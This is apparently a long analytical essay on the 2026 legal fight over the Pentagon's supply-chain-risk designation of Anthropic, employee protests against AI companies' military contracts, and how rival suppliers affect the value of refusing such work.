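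A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and directed the department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic would have to keep serving the department for up to six months.

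Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, including work it did as a subcontractor.

The department wrote its justification only after the announcement. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on March 2, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received a notice on March 4 but saw the department's reasoning only after suing.

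Michael argued in the memo that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and used the talks for publicity. He also complained that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the later appeals ruling, connects this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood.

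On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They never reached an agreement, and within days the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two laws and two courts

Congress wrote the older law, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through components from a global supply chain. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must decide in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must explain this to Congress. The exclusion applies only to certain sensitive military systems and the equipment bought for them. It does not cover other agencies or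 a contractor's unrelated business.

Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply chain risk to include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.

According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, a company excluded under the 2018 law can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. It asked the D.C. Circuit to review the section 4713 designation, and it sued in California over the section 3252 designation, Trump's directive and Hegseth's order to contractors.

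| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious additions and other subversion | The same, and other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Result | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

The courts disagreed early. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended all the measures she was reviewing, though she did not require the department to use Claude. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI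 during a war. The US campaign against Iran had begun on February 28.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She entered final judgment and vacated the section 3252 designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) of the law firm Jones Walker.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The government argued that the dispute concerned a contract and involved no protected speech. Lin replied that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on government use of AI, a matter of public importance even when it comes up in a negotiation. She also pointed to the officials' written statements, in which Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to treat it as a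 risk.

This was enough for Lin to find that speech had been a substantial motive, so the government had to prove that it would have imposed the penalties anyway. She concluded that it had not proved this. The two limits had been in place for two years without alarming anyone at the department. She saw no explanation for announcing the penalties on social media, before any formal finding, except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

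Courts apply a more lenient test to the government when it acts as an employer or a customer, and its lawyers asked Lin to use that test. She refused because the officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, though she thought Anthropic would have won under the lenient test too. She also asked whether the government could terminate a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

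Lin then turned to the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. Before the government brands a company a security risk and bars it from federal work, it must normally disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond. Nine days earlier the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, which the department had labelled a Chinese military company. Officials may act first in an emergency, but Lin found no evidence of one. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable a deployed model, and a hearing would have let the company explain at once that it could not.

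She also found no basis for the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its product. In her view, Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the department replace Claude. By then the government was mainly arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of the model, and that the company's public hostility was a reason to distrust it. Lin objected that many technology suppliers could tamper with an update. The government's interpretation would let it treat any supplier who asked awkward questions or bargained stubbornly as a potential adversary.

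The department had also failed to follow the required procedures. Hegseth did not discuss any less intrusive measure in his letters to Congress. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so instead, while negotiating with the company. The government also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

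Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also said the department could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Under her ruling, a supplier in Anthropic's position would be safe from punishment but could still lose the customer.

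### The appeals court's ruling for the department

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The majority relied on the word "manipulate", reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and could do so in a way that denies the department a function it wants. Anthropic's intentions did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though the majority had no reason to doubt that those intentions were noble.

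Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The judges answered that the department would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument is better than Michael's because it does not require Anthropic to have access to a deployed model. The department's own tests reduce the risk from new versions but do not remove it.

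At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it would still be unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude.

Anthropic also argued that the department should have tried something less drastic. The majority held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every use of Claude by every major contractor.

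The department had skipped the usual advance notice, claiming urgency. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had received the supporting materials on March 19 and responded to them, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The judges also accepted that urgency allowed the department to hear Anthropic after excluding it. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic had pointed out that the department was demanding up to six more months of service from the supplier it had just declared dangerous. The department could reply that it could not safely switch overnight, which would explain the delay in removing Claude but not why it couldn't take a week to hear Anthropic's side first.

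Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) presents the majority's reasoning on free speech at length. The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but they found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the department had still given it a $200 million agreement. Negotiations continued after Amodei's January essay. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term he considered essential, and even in his angry post he complained about how the company did business.

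The two rulings do not conflict over the meaning of "supply chain risk". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which defines the term more narrowly.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the 2018 law did not cover Anthropic either. "Manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she interpreted it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She wrote that Congress had not intended it to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She therefore did not need to decide the free speech question. She also warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

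Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's interpretation, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's record points to different threats.

The majority's interpretation fits the literal text, but it has few obvious limits. Every AI developer shapes its model through training, and a developer that runs filters on military requests can deny a function more directly than Anthropic could. On this interpretation, the definition seems to cover all of them, and the secretary decides which ones to exclude. He must still find that national security justifies excluding a supplier, but judges will usually defer to him on that. Henderson's interpretation limits the law more clearly, but officials would need some other authority to remove an openly restrictive supplier from their contractors' products.

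### Speech or refusal

The two courts disagreed about why the department acted, partly because they assigned the burden of proof differently. In California, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same steps without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the speech had caused its exclusion. Lin was also reviewing Trump's directive and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went much further than removing Claude from the department's supply chain.

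The timing does not settle the question, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the department in the same public statement. The best evidence for the appeals court's view is that Hegseth threatened the designation at a meeting on February 24, two days before that statement, unless Anthropic accepted the term. The best evidence for Lin's view is Michael's memo, which lists the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for calling it a threat. The scale of the response also supports her view, because a department worried about a contract term may need to remove Claude from military systems, but it gains no security by forbidding a contractor to use Claude for payroll.

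Most likely the refusal provoked the department, and the publicity made its response harsher. When motives are mixed like this, the result can depend on which side has to prove what.

The appeals court's view would limit how far the First Amendment protects other suppliers' usage restrictions. A company could argue publicly that the military should not use its model for surveillance, but if it wrote that limit into a contract and refused to remove it, the government could exclude the company for refusing.

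### The appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

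The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, on April 2, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin has since replaced the injunction with a final judgment, so the government would now have to challenge that judgment. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that the two rulings could lead to years of appeals.

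Under the current rulings, the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the systems that contractors supply to it. Lin's judgment blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to end contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The case for the government

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

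He argues that voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to pay for it, but the public has no such control over Anthropic's executives. If those executives can decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, they hold public power without answering to the public. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might still object to a supplier that refused to let its model help defend an ally.

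A restriction also makes military planning less certain, even if the supplier never invokes it, because officers must guess how the supplier would interpret it.

These arguments explain why the department might want a different supplier. To justify a supply chain designation, the government also needs a reason why ending its own purchases would not be enough. It has one, because contractors sell the military products that include Claude, so the department could cancel its agreement with Anthropic and still depend on Claude without knowing it.

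The government's lawyers made this argument in California. Lin answered that Michael's memo did not mention the problem, and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with a company the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and some versions of Claude might qualify, so the government's point has some merit, although the department did not give it as a reason when it acted.

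### The case for the supplier

Anthropic's position was that a manufacturer may decline to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe, and the customer may then buy from someone else. It did not claim the right to run military operations. Hegseth had said that the department had many other suppliers. If so, Anthropic's refusal could not block an operation, because a refusal does that only when the customer cannot replace the product in time. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude was a serious burden, but officials evidently thought they could do it.

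A buyer also benefits when suppliers are honest about what their products cannot do. Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, told the department that the model would be unreliable in autonomous weapons. If such a warning can lead to exclusion, the next supplier has a reason to play down its doubts or avoid military work. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the measures threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations reported that their members, who sell to the government, feared similar treatment without prior findings or process.

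The accountability argument can also support Anthropic. Voters elect Congress too, and Congress decided when officials may exclude a supplier and what steps they must take first. If a secretary goes beyond those limits, he overrides a decision that elected representatives made.

Anthropic's supporters in the D.C. Circuit included former secretaries of the armed services and former senior national security officials, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. These former officials might have been expected to favour military discretion. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies were competing for the same work.

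The government has strong reasons to stop buying Claude and to remove it from military systems, but these are not reasons for a contractor to end unrelated business with Anthropic or for civilian agencies to stop using the model. Anthropic has strong arguments against being punished, but they don't entitle it to keep Claude in a contractor's military products on terms the department rejects.

The section 4713 exclusion is the hardest case because it both removes a product the department may reasonably not want and labels the company a national security risk. Other customers associate that label with spies and saboteurs, and may not know that it came from a dispute over contract terms.

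### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic feared losing much more revenue from its other customers than the $200 million agreement was worth. It told Lin's court that, if the measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. A company seeking relief has reason to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the figures. By September, according to Reuters, Anthropic said the designation had already cost it billions in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of its initial public offering.

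Customers reacted before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about the measures. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work was unrelated to defence. Several law firms told clients that contractors might do best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. The government later conceded that Hegseth's order had no legal basis, but a company that depends on military contracts has little reason to risk defying the head of the department.

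It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's existing federal contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with the company. But the government's lawyers told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and argued that the company therefore did not need an injunction.

While the lawsuits continued, other officials were seeking access to Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing officials from several agencies. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency belongs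 to the Department of War, so part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the department's leaders called the company an unacceptable risk.

Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage. It also suggests that the quality of Anthropic's models gave the company some protection. A supplier with an ordinary product would have had less to offer the rest of the government after the department cut it off.

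The share offering still went ahead in November 2026. Investors who bought in could have known about the military exclusion and evidently did not think it threatened the company's survival.

That does not mean refusing was cheap. Nobody can say what the shares would have been worth without the dispute, and by November Lin had blocked the measures that threatened the most revenue. The government had already pointed to Anthropic's growth during the spring as a sign that the company had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight, because the growth came after her injunction had suspended the measures. Anthropic waited four weeks for that injunction, and a small company that earned most of its money from defence contractors might not have survived the wait.

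## What employees can force

Anthropic's leaders refused the Department of War. Leaders at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have been less willing to turn down military work, and employees have tried to make them do so. Employees have no formal say over contracts, but AI companies depend on people who are hard to replace. Those people can leave, decline an assignment or take their objections to the press. A company is most likely to give way when it would lose more in staff and reputation than the contract is worth.

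### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract for Project Maven, in which the Defense Department used AI to analyse drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They asked him to cancel Maven and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 people eventually signed.

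Managers defended the contract at first. Google called its work "non-offensive", and a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the project, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* recounts. About a dozen employees then resigned over the contract, Fortune (2018) reported. On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for Google, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*.

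That month Google also published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". This was less than the employees had asked for, because Google could still sell other services to armed forces. But later in 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because the work might have conflicted with the principles.

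Giving up Maven itself cost Google little, since the contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web. The employees had changed what Google did, but the military still got its software from other suppliers. The Next Web names Palantir as the successor, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft. Maven had several contractors, so both may be right about different parts of the work.

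### How the weapons pledge ended

The pledge lasted less than seven years. In the meantime Google went back to military contracting, and in December 2022 won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth $9 billion. In May 2024 about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. They made up roughly 5 per cent of the laboratory, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*.

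On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying they had always required the benefits of a project to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He also said that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

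Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left DeepMind over its military work, disputes this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), arguing that a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. He is right that the text changed in substance. Under the old principles, Google could not build a weapon even if its managers thought the benefits were large, and under the new ones it can. Hassabis's point about a more dangerous world is a reason for the change, but it does not show that nothing changed.

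The employees had won a published policy, but Google's managers wrote its principles and could rewrite them without asking the staff.

### Sit-ins over Israeli contracts

On April 16, 2024, employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company drop Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in total within a week, saying they had disrupted their colleagues' work. The organisers said some of them had only been bystanders. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the workplace was not a place to debate politics, and Google kept the contract.

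A group of Microsoft employees campaigned against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed two of them in October 2024, after they held an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. Others interrupted the company's fiftieth anniversary celebration in April 2025. In August protesters occupied the office of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and the company dismissed at least four people over that month's protests. About a month later, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

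The protesters deserve some of the credit, because employees' complaints helped prompt Microsoft's first review of the contracts. But Microsoft acted only after the Guardian published evidence from leaked documents and intelligence sources, and it kept most of the Israeli business that the protesters wanted it to end. The protesters' campaign probably made the Guardian's evidence harder to ignore. At Google, no comparable disclosure supported the sit-ins, and the Nimbus contract gave the company much less room to withdraw.

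### The letters of 2026

In February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total eventually reached nearly 900.

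OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. On March 2 OpenAI published stronger wording on surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, its head of hardware and robotics, left and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

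The new wording is the clearest concession any of the 2026 protests won, although nobody can separate the employees' influence from the customers'. OpenAI stayed in the agreement and kept the "all lawful purposes" licence.

Google's employees had more warning, but their letter came very late. On April 27, more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked CEO Sundar Pichai to reject a proposed deal for classified work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that Google could not monitor its models on a classified network, so only a complete refusal would keep the company from being associated with harmful uses. They also wanted Google to disclose its military contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees (Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026)).

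Google confirmed the deal the next day. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". The letter gathered about 1,000 signatures in the following week, but Google did not reconsider. Several employees resigned over the next six months, including Turner and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori had joined to work on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. She stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday.

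On the day Google confirmed the agreement, Bloomberg reported that the company had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google told the government it lacked resources, but internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review. So Google's internal process could still stop a project, at least one that was plainly for a weapon. Turner doubts that such a review can do much about a general licence, because the government will not tell Google when it uses Gemini, Google's main AI model, to help choose a target.

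The table compares the main protests.

| Protest | What employees asked for | Participants | What management did | How long any concession lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signers, about a dozen resignations | Let the contract lapse and published AI principles | The weapons pledge ended in February 2025 |
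| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | End the Israeli cloud contract | Sit-ins at two offices | Dismissed about 50 people | No concession |
| Microsoft, 2024–2025 | End Israeli military contracts | Small groups of protesters | Dismissed several people, and cut off some services after a leak | Microsoft has announced no reversal |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 900 signers | OpenAI signed, then strengthened its wording; Google signed in April | OpenAI's wording dates from March 2026 |
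| Google, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 signers, later about 1,000 | Signed the next day | No concession |

The size of a protest does not explain these results very well. Several hundred people, some of them senior, signed the April letter and got nothing. OpenAI made changes after relatively few of its employees had signed the joint letter, but it was also losing customers.

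### Turner's attempt to recruit one executive

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that a few people did matter, above all Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on Gemini. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that if Dean threatened to resign, Pichai might decide the contract was not worth it.

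Turner first collected about 250 signatures from colleagues to show Dean he had their support. He got several senior employees to say they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. He also spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal to give Dean specific terms to ask for. The proposal would have barred Google's AI from weapons that lacked appropriate human control over each engagement, and from using bulk data to profile people not already under investigation, but it would still have allowed missile defence. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance with the weapons rule, and a panel of senior staff would have advised on contracts.

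Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March, a bold step for a senior executive of a competitor. Turner met him for lunch that month and suggested that he lead the review panel, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him to people who reported to them. Turner says that nobody gave him an assessment before Google signed. He left out most of what people told him in private, so readers cannot tell from his account what Dean may have done privately. Dean's departure from Google in August does not look like a resignation in protest, since he left to start a company in which Google planned to invest, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.

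The campaign may have delayed the deal. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March in which people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. The brief that Dean and others signed added to their concern. A history of protest can therefore make a company less attractive to a military customer, even when its managers want the contract. It also gives the customer a reason to insist on terms that prevent a later withdrawal, as Israel did with Nimbus.

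### Why the pressure worked better in 2018

Many current and former employees think staff have lost influence since Maven. The weaker labour market is a common explanation. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had made it harder to organise, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers.

This is plausible for ordinary software engineers but less so for leading AI researchers. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing people. By August, several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left for competing laboratories, and the newest version of Gemini was months late (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). These researchers were hard to replace, so they should have had influence. But a resignation puts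 pressure on managers to drop a contract only if they believe that dropping it would prevent the resignation. A researcher who wanted to avoid the Pentagon's terms also had fewer places to go, because most of Google's large competitors had accepted them.

Google's dismissals in 2024 probably discouraged some employees. About a third of those who signed the April 2026 letter asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. But the other two-thirds let the organisers use their names, and the dismissals had been for sit-ins rather than for signing letters. Fear therefore explains the lack of disruptive protest better than it explains the failure of the letter.

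Secrecy seems to have mattered more. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never clearly told its staff that it was negotiating the classified contract, and a DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the letter. The 2018 protesters had months to gather signatures against a contract that was already running and would soon need renewal, while the 2026 protesters delivered their letter one day before the deal became public.

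This may be part of the reason for the lower numbers. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and the Maven signers were nearly 5 per cent of them. By late 2025 it had about 190,000, and the 1,000 people who eventually signed the April letter were about 0.5 per cent. Managers could more easily treat the later signers as a small group of dissenters.

Military work had also become more normal by 2026. Google's Gemini was already available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems, and the company told the press that it was proud to support national security. Employees who had joined after 2018 may have expected such contracts. The organisers were opposing an extension of existing work, whereas the Maven protesters could present the contract they opposed as a break with what Google stood for.

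Rival suppliers alone cannot explain the difference, since other companies were ready to take over Maven too. Refusing had also become riskier. Nobody punished Google for leaving a small contract in 2018, but by 2026 its managers had just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Google also does much other government business and faces antitrust cases, and Turner warned colleagues that both made the company likely to give in.

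The higher cost and the secrecy together explain more than the labour market does, at least for AI researchers. But this compares only two disputes at one company, and several things changed between them.

### What surveys of AI workers found

Surveys can help show what people who did not sign a letter think, although the more careful ones are several years old. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 replied, about 17 per cent of those invited. Respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics.

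Around the same time, Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States. Most felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and about a quarter felt negative. The sample was small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer either survey. Both surveys predate today's general-purpose models and the dispute with Anthropic.

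If opinion has not changed much, a request to refuse autonomous weapons should attract more support than a request to refuse all military work. The joint letter in February made a narrow request of this kind. The April letter asked for much more, on the grounds that Google could not enforce a narrow limit on a classified network. That argument was reasonable, but it meant asking colleagues who accepted logistics or translation work to oppose that work too.

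### Whether employees speak for anyone else

Managers have answered that a company should not let a group of its staff decide what an elected government may buy. Altman said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. People who sign protest letters are self-selected, and even a majority of Google's staff would mostly represent well-paid technical workers. Some of Google's users and many voters presumably want the armed forces to have the best available software. The signers' colleagues may also disagree with them. DeepMind says it has listened to employees who want a union and to those who oppose one.

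This is a good argument against employees who claim to represent the public. It is weaker against employees who say only that they do not want to build something themselves. It also does not show that managers speak for the public, since nobody elected them either. Employees may also know things that voters do not. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune pointed out that nobody had trained or evaluated Google's general-purpose models specifically for weapons or surveillance, a technical warning that officials should want to hear.

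### The DeepMind union

Some employees in London now want a formal role. Fortune (2026) reported that two unions asked Google in May 2026 to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 DeepMind staff. Google declined but offered talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that employees would vote soon.

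The organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Management says the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports management, because a union that wins recognition through the committee gains bargaining rights over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss other matters, but it would not have to. Staff have some influence even without a union. After Liguori published a clause in her contract that barred her from ever disparaging DeepMind, the company began considering changes to such clauses for existing employees.

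Even if the organisers won the right to refuse projects, that right might not cover the work they object to most. An engineer on Maven could ask to leave the project, but a researcher who improves Gemini improves it for every customer, including the Pentagon, and may never work on anything labelled military. To avoid contributing at all, that researcher would have to stop working on the model or persuade Google not to sell it to the military.

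## When rivals accept the terms: replacement suppliers, joint refusal and public law

A company that refuses a contract, like an employee who refuses an assignment, may be replaced by someone who accepts. When Anthropic turned down the Department of War's terms on February 26, 2026, three competitors already held agreements with the department from the previous summer. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted terms for classified work earlier that week, so the department had a willing supplier before Anthropic's deadline on February 27. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the deadline, and Google reached its own on April 28.

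### How hard the switch was

Moving the work took longer than signing the agreements because Claude was already built into the Maven Smart System. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reported that Microsoft asked the California court to intervene, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change their products and contracts "immediately" and that this could "hamper" soldiers. Microsoft had a stake as an investor in Anthropic, but the six months President Trump allowed for phasing out Claude support its argument.

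Other models were doing some of the same work. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration from June in which the department's chief digital and AI officer said that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. The officer made the declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, where evidence of Grok's military value presumably helped the company, and it does not show that Grok could do everything Claude did. The department could evidently fight without Anthropic's cooperation, although its own National Security Agency reportedly still wanted the company's newest model.

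Congress may make the next change of supplier easier. The Senate's draft of the annual defence authorisation act, published as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require AI contracts to let the government move data, models and applications between suppliers without unreasonable barriers. It would also have the department offer more models on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. Any large buyer would want this protection against high prices and outages. With these changes, a supplier's refusal would disrupt the department less. That would weaken the supplier's bargaining position, but it would also give officials less reason to punish the supplier for refusing.

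### The arithmetic of separate refusals

Suppose five companies could do a job and each independently refuses with probability 0.8. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 67 per cent. With ten companies, it rises to about 89 per cent. For even a 50 per cent chance that all five refuse, each would have to refuse with probability of about 0.87.

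In practice, companies' refusals are not independent, which can make a complete refusal more or less likely. Companies that hire from the same small group of researchers and read the same warnings about a model's reliability may refuse for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where either all refuse or all accept, the chance of a complete refusal is 80 per cent, the same as for any one company.

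But one company's refusal also changes the choice facing the others. It leaves a contract open, and if the government punishes the company that refused, the others learn that they risk punishment too. Suppose the first of five companies refuses with probability 0.8, and its punishment lowers the probability that each of the other four refuses to 0.5. If those four decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8 × 0.5⁴, or 5 per cent.

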